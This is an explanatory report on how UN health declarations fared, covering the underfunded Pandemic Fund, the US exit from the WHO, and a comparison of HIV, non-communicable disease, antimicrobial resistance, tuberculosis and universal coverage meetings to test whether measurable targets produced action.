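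Since November 2022, these pledges have averaged about $0.8 billion a year, or 8% of the $10 billion annual gap that governments had acknowledged. The fund's managers say that $1.4 billion in grants has "unlocked" another $10.1 billion, with $4.0 billion from the recipient countries' own budgets and $6.1 billion from international partners. Some of that money might have gone to the same projects without the grants. Even if all the international money were new, it and the grants would total roughly $2 billion a year, leaving about four-fifths of the gap unfilled.

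The Pandemic Fund says countries asked for more than six times as much as it could give in its first three rounds, so the shortage isn't due to a lack of projects. In the third round, in February 2026, its board divided $499.6 million among 20 projects.

The reconvened panel cited an estimate that future pandemics will cost the world more than $700 billion a year on average. Such estimates are very uncertain, but if this one is roughly right, spending the full $30 billion a year would pay for itself by preventing just over 4% of the losses. Governments agree on the danger and roughly on the price, but they have left this fairly cheap precaution mostly unfunded.

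Countries' readiness is harder to judge. The 2025 panel wrote that the world was in many ways "perhaps more vulnerable" than in 2020, despite better technology. In 2022 high-income countries spent about $122 per person on preparing for and responding to pandemics, and low-income countries about $3.50, most of it from foreign donors. Some of the fund's projects report progress, such as closer coordination between ministries in 44 of the first 47, but these results are self-reported. The panel found no system that routinely compares countries' readiness. One assessment is voluntary, another relies on governments to score themselves, and a third, independent index lacks regular funding. Without a common measure, it is difficult to tell whether a government has neglected its promise to "prioritize" pandemics.

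On the day the General Assembly voted in October 2026, the WHO's centre for detecting outbreaks launched a five-year strategy with a measurable target of spotting new threats within 24 hours. The target did not come from the declaration.

The WHO has less money for such plans. In 2023 the United States joined the consensus on the UN declaration, in which governments committed to "adequate and predictable funding" for the WHO. Sixteen months later, on his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the country to leave the agency. The United States had been the WHO's largest funder, and its withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The other members agreed to raise their dues by 20%, but the WHO still cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion.

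A government must give a year's notice to leave the WHO, but it can abandon a political declaration at once and without telling anyone. The 2023 declaration neither delayed the American decision to withdraw nor imposed a penalty for it. Trump had already tried to leave the WHO in 2020, so there was no reason to expect a paragraph approved by his predecessor's diplomats to stop him.

As a global priority, pandemics have received a UN meeting every three years, some new rules, a treaty that countries cannot sign yet, and a fund with less than a tenth of the money its designers wanted. Most dangers get less, but the signers of the 2023 statement presumably hoped for something better when they asked governments to make AI a priority alongside pandemics.

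## Five United Nations health declarations compared

The 2023 declaration on pandemics is one of several non-binding declarations the UN General Assembly has issued since 2001, each at a special meeting on a particular health problem. Because the same body issued them all but only some contain measurable targets, comparing them is a rough test of whether specific wording leads to more action.

*Political rationale, aims, and outcomes of health-related high-level meetings and special sessions* (Rodi, Obermeyer and colleagues, 2022) compares five United Nations health meetings. They covered HIV/AIDS (2001), non-communicable diseases such as cancer, heart disease and diabetes (2011), antimicrobial resistance (2016), tuberculosis (2018) and universal health coverage (2019). Antimicrobial resistance is the ability of bacteria and other microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them. Universal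 health coverage means that everyone can get the care they need without financial ruin.

### What the study measured

The researchers read UN and WHO documents from 1990 to 2020 and communiqués from the G7, G8 and G20. They searched medical journals and newspapers, took funding figures from public databases, and interviewed WHO staff who had helped organise the meetings. One of the five researchers worked at the WHO's office at the UN. That researcher and the WHO staff had some reason to think the meetings were worthwhile, which makes the study's fairly gloomy results more believable.

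They judged each meeting by what happened afterwards to four things:

- national commitments, such as plans with budgets and progress towards agreed targets
- international commitments, such as a place on the agenda of the G20 or among the UN's development goals
- domestic funding
- international funding

The researchers first planned to compare the politics behind each meeting with changes in the disease itself, and added these four measures after seeing their initial data. They also checked whether each declaration contained SMART targets (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound). In the HIV declaration, for example, governments aimed to raise annual spending on the epidemic in poorer countries to between $7 billion and $10 billion by 2005.

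The first table shows the factors the researchers thought might matter. The Oslo Group is a network of seven foreign ministers who work together on health.

| Factor | HIV | Non-communicable diseases | Resistance | Tuberculosis | Universal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus built beforehand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Secretary-general personally committed | Yes | No | No | No | No |
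| Security Council involved | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Support from civil society | Extensive | Some | Some | Some | None |
| Central role for the UN Economic and Social Council | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Central role for the World Economic Forum | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Discussed by the G7, G8 or G20 | G8 | None | G7, G20 | G20 | G7 |
| Oslo Group introduced the draft resolution | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
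| SMART targets | Many | Few | None | Few | Few |
| Follow-up meetings | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The second table shows what followed the declarations. The researchers thought it was too early to judge most of the results for universal health coverage and some of the results for tuberculosis.

| Outcome | HIV | Non-communicable diseases | Resistance | Tuberculosis | Universal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
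| National commitments | Increased | Increased | Increased | Increased | Too early |
| International commitments | Increased | Increased | Increased | Increased (early result) | Increased (early result) |
| Domestic funding | Increased | Stagnant | Stagnant | Increased, but insufficient | Too early |
| International funding | Increased | Increased, but insufficient | Increased, but insufficient | Stagnant | Too early |
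| Effect on the health problem | Strong | Limited | Limited | Too early | Too early |

HIV clearly did best. Rodi and colleagues think it was the only one of the five where the commitment that followed probably helped to reverse the course of the disease. But HIV also had nearly every advantage in the first table, including targets and the Security Council's involvement, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

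The declaration on antimicrobial resistance had no SMART targets, yet international commitment and funding both rose after it, while domestic funding stagnated. The tuberculosis declaration had four such targets, and after it domestic funding rose but international funding stagnated. If targets help, other factors can evidently outweigh them.

Weak consensus may explain some of the trouble with tuberculosis. The Oslo Group's first draft of the resolution, agreed in Geneva, did not mention a UN meeting on the disease. Namibia proposed the meeting late, in New York, at South Africa's suggestion, and not every government agreed. Britain and Sweden, by contrast, had spent a long time lobbying other governments about antimicrobial resistance so that nothing in the proposal would surprise them.

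Five cases are very few for a table with ten factors. The study also looked at the world as a whole, so it could not tell whether the countries that took a declaration most seriously were the ones that improved. According to the study, attribution "can only be hypothesized", and good outcomes might reflect conditions already favourable before the meetings.

### The money for HIV

Aid for HIV in poorer countries rose from nearly $1.6 billion in 2001 to nearly $12 billion in 2011. No comparable rise followed the other meetings. Aid for non-communicable diseases rose from $548 million in 2011 to $825 million in 2017, when it was about 2% of all health aid. One database shows annual research funding for antimicrobial resistance falling from $1.4 billion in 2017 to $830 million in 2020. Funds for preventing, diagnosing and treating tuberculosis in poorer countries rose only from $6.1 billion in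 2017 to $6.5 billion in 2020.

Campaigners saw the 2001 UN meeting on HIV as a precedent early on. In *The hope and the promise of the UN Resolution on non-communicable diseases*, Alleyne, Stuckler and Alwan (2010) wrote that it had sparked commitments by heads of state and "paved the way" for more funding. They expected a meeting on non-communicable diseases to bring change too. Governments promised "adequate, predictable and sustained" resources for these diseases in 2011, and used almost the same words in 2014 and 2018 (Collins, Karapici and Berlina, 2025, *Investing in Addressing NCDs and Mental Health Conditions*). Yet the diseases still received less than 2.3% of health aid in 2023, so a UN meeting was not enough to repeat what had happened with HIV.

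It is hard to establish how much the HIV declaration contributed to the increase, because most of the likely causes didn't originate with it. Effective drug combinations had been available in rich countries since 1996. In February 2001, four months before the declaration, the Indian company Cipla offered a year's supply for $350, a small fraction of the usual price. The declaration therefore can't have started the fall in prices, although the money that came later paid for many more people to take the drugs.

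The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria provided nearly $24.5 billion for HIV programmes between 2002 and 2020. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, had called for such a fund in April 2001, and the United States pledged the first $200 million in May. Governments endorsed the fund in their June declaration, and it began work in January 2002. The declaration probably made it easier for other governments to contribute, but the idea and the first pledge came before it.

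The largest programme was the US President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which accounted for nearly $76 billion in pledges between 2003 and 2019. When President George W. Bush announced it in January 2003, he told Congress that the price of the drugs had fallen from $12,000 a year to under $300. He did not mention the declaration. That is weak evidence that the declaration did not influence him, since an American president had little to gain from crediting the UN, but falling prices explain the timing well.

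The course of the disease fits this account. New infections peaked in the 1990s, before the declaration, while deaths rose until about 2004 and then fell as treatment spread. The declaration may still have mattered by giving activists a spending figure to demand. Total funding reached nearly $9.3 billion in 2006, which suggests governments met or nearly met the spending target. But Rodi and colleagues report that no country reached the declaration's targets, even for HIV.

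HIV activists had also been campaigning for well over a decade by 2001, and the Security Council had discussed the epidemic in 2000. The declaration came out of an already strong movement that would have kept pressing governments without it.

### Plans against drug resistance

Most countries wrote national plans after the resistance declaration of 2016, which had no SMART targets. This is not clear evidence that vague wording works, because the WHO's members had already adopted a global action plan in 2015 and agreed that every country should have a national plan by May 2017. *Mitigating antimicrobial resistance (AMR) using implementation research* notes that governments endorsed the 2015 resolution in the UN declaration.

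The number of countries with a plan on antimicrobial resistance rose from 79 in 2017 to 170 by 2024, according to *Implementing the global action plan on antimicrobial resistance* (WHO, FAO, UNEP and WOAH, 2025). *Soft governance against superbugs* (Heinzel and Koenig-Archibugi, 2023) attributes most of the increase to the WHO's plan and its deadline, and describes the UN declaration as political backing for them. That seems right, though nobody can say how many health ministries would have ignored the WHO without heads of government backing it.

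Resistant bacteria cross borders, so a government gains more from restricting antibiotics if its neighbours do the same. Many governments will therefore act once they see enough others acting, which explains why they did so here without any threat of punishment. The data fit this explanation. When the share of a region's countries with plans rose by ten percentage points, a country without one became three to six percentage points more likely to adopt one the next year. This is the same chain reaction as among the ten worried officials in a ministry, and it is good evidence that a non-binding text can work through common knowledge. It worked here partly because each government could see that others had taken a specific step, adopting a plan.

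However, of the 170 countries with plans in 2024, 124 said they were carrying them out, and only 18 had set aside money for them in the national budget. *The WHO costing and budgeting tool for national action plans* gives a higher figure, 20% of plans fully funded in 2020–21, so the share depends a good deal on what is asked about funding. By either measure, most governments that reached step 3 on the scale did not reach step 4.

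Even these figures may be too high, because governments report on themselves. In *Coverage of policies to improve antimicrobial stewardship in human medicine*, a survey of experts found plans in 67% of low- and middle-income countries, while governments reported them in 86%. The gap was much wider for systems that monitor antibiotic use. About two-thirds of the governments said they had one, but the experts found one in about a tenth of countries.

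Findings differ on whether the plans changed how people use antibiotics (step 5). Heinzel and Koenig-Archibugi studied 191 countries from 2000 to 2018 and found that each year of carrying out a plan was associated with about 5% less antibiotic use. Having a plan without carrying it out made no difference. O'Neill, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *An assessment of antimicrobial resistance national action plans*, found that plans had no significant effect on total retail sales of antibiotics in 68 countries from 2014 to 2023.

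Researchers did find that in countries with better plans, about three percentage points of antibiotic sales moved from drugs that doctors should use sparingly to safer first choices. But Germany and Switzerland drove this result, and both had adopted their plans in 2015, before the UN declaration. They may stand out only because researchers have been able to observe them the longest.

The 5% estimate looks optimistic. It relies on governments' reports of their own actions, and its data end in 2018, when most plans were a year or two old. Both studies do suggest that a plan achieves little unless it is carried out. Jørgensen, Nguyen Thanh and colleagues (2025), in *Association between national action and trends in antibiotic resistance*, found that countries reporting more action had better trends in antibiotic use and resistance, but those trends ran from 2000 to 2016, too early for the UN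 declaration to explain them. Since then, a third of the countries have reported doing less.

It may also be too early to judge fairly. A 2026 study summarised in EMJ's *AMR Governance Improving, But Resistance Still Rising* detected no changes in resistance until about five years after countries introduced their plans.

### The targets added in 2024

Governments met again in September 2024 and this time agreed on numbers. FAO, UNEP, WHO and WOAH's *World leaders commit to decisive action on antimicrobial resistance* (2024) lists the main ones:

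- 10% fewer deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 2030, from an estimated 4.95 million a year
- funded national plans in at least 60% of countries by 2030, with the help of $100 million in "catalytic" funding
- at least 70% of the antibiotics people take to come from the WHO's safer "Access" group

They also asked for an independent evidence panel in 2025 and a new global action plan by 2026. A draft of the plan appeared in May 2026. They promised only to reduce antibiotic use "meaningfully" on farms, where the industry opposes restrictions in many countries. The South Centre's *Leveraging the Antimicrobial Resistance Declarations of 2024 to Reduce the Burden* (2025) argued that the commitments fell short on funding and misuse.

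The funding target will be demanding if "funded" means a line in the national budget, because the number of countries with one would have to rise from 18 to about 117 in six years. The target for deaths is harder to interpret. The estimate was 4.95 million for 2019 and 4.71 million for 2021, so the world was apparently almost halfway to the target three years before governments set it. The two estimates may not be strictly comparable, and the pandemic changed which infections people caught, so even a specific, dated target can be a poor measure of what governments do.

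### Tuberculosis after the deadline

The tuberculosis targets came due in 2022, after Rodi and colleagues had finished their study. In 2018, governments had promised to treat 40 million people over five years and give preventive treatment to at least 30 million. They had also promised to raise $13 billion a year for these services by 2022, and $2 billion a year for research (Global Fund, 2019).

Governments missed all four targets. About 34 million people received treatment, or 84% of the target, and about 15.5 million received preventive treatment, roughly half the target. Funding for services was $5.8 billion in 2022, less than in 2017. Research funding reached only about half its target.

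The 84% figure makes the declaration look more effective than it was. Health services were already reporting 6.4 million cases a year in 2017 (Sakamoto, Lee and colleagues, 2019, *Challenges and opportunities for eliminating tuberculosis*). Five years at that rate would have meant about 32 million people, so the promised increase was about 8 million and the actual increase was about 2 million. COVID-19 closed clinics and diverted staff for much of the period, and the result would surely have been better without it. But Rodi and colleagues found that between the meeting and the pandemic, deaths and new cases fell at about the same pace as they had before the meeting.

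Governments far exceeded one smaller target. They had promised preventive tuberculosis treatment to 6 million people living with HIV and reached more than 11 million. HIV programmes already had clinics, money and regular contact with these patients. No existing programme regularly saw the people who share a home with a tuberculosis patient, and governments fell far short of their target for that group.

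A few months before the UN meeting, the experts whom Sakamoto and colleagues consulted in Japan doubted how much it would achieve. Health problems were reaching the General Assembly so often that another meeting might not get leaders' attention. Governments later held three health meetings there in one week, in September 2023, on pandemics, universal health coverage and tuberculosis.

The targets made the failure easy to see, because anyone can compare 34 million with 40 million. This gives governments that fear being held to their words, as some seemed to over pandemics, a reason to prefer texts without numbers.

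### Who weakens the wording

Companies may prefer such texts too. *Thinking Politically About UN Political Declarations* (Buse, Mialon and Jones, 2021) discusses an analysis of the 2018 declaration on non-communicable diseases, a follow-up to the 2011 declaration. The analysts read 159 submissions from governments, companies, charities and academics, and compared the first draft with the final text. Charities, academics and poorer countries wanted stricter rules on products that cause disease. Companies and rich countries opposed such rules and favoured partnerships with industry.

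The final text suited the companies better. It does not mention taxes on sugary drinks, although the WHO recommends them as a cost-effective measure, and it barely addresses conflicts of interest. When governments added disputed subjects, they kept the commitments weak, for example by relying mostly on voluntary limits on marketing to children.

This suggests but doesn't show that the companies caused the changes. Rich countries wanted much the same things, perhaps because of lobbying at home or for reasons of their own. Buse and colleagues also want to keep some companies out of these negotiations, as governments already do with tobacco firms under the WHO's tobacco treaty.

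The 2018 text contrasts with the HIV declaration of 2016, which had dated targets, a stated cost and annual reports to the General Assembly. The commercial interests also differed. A drug company usually gains when governments promise to treat more people, while a soft-drink company loses when they promise to tax sugar. Governments may therefore find measurable targets easiest to agree on, and to meet, where few powerful interests object. If so, some of the apparent benefit of specific wording comes from weak opposition.
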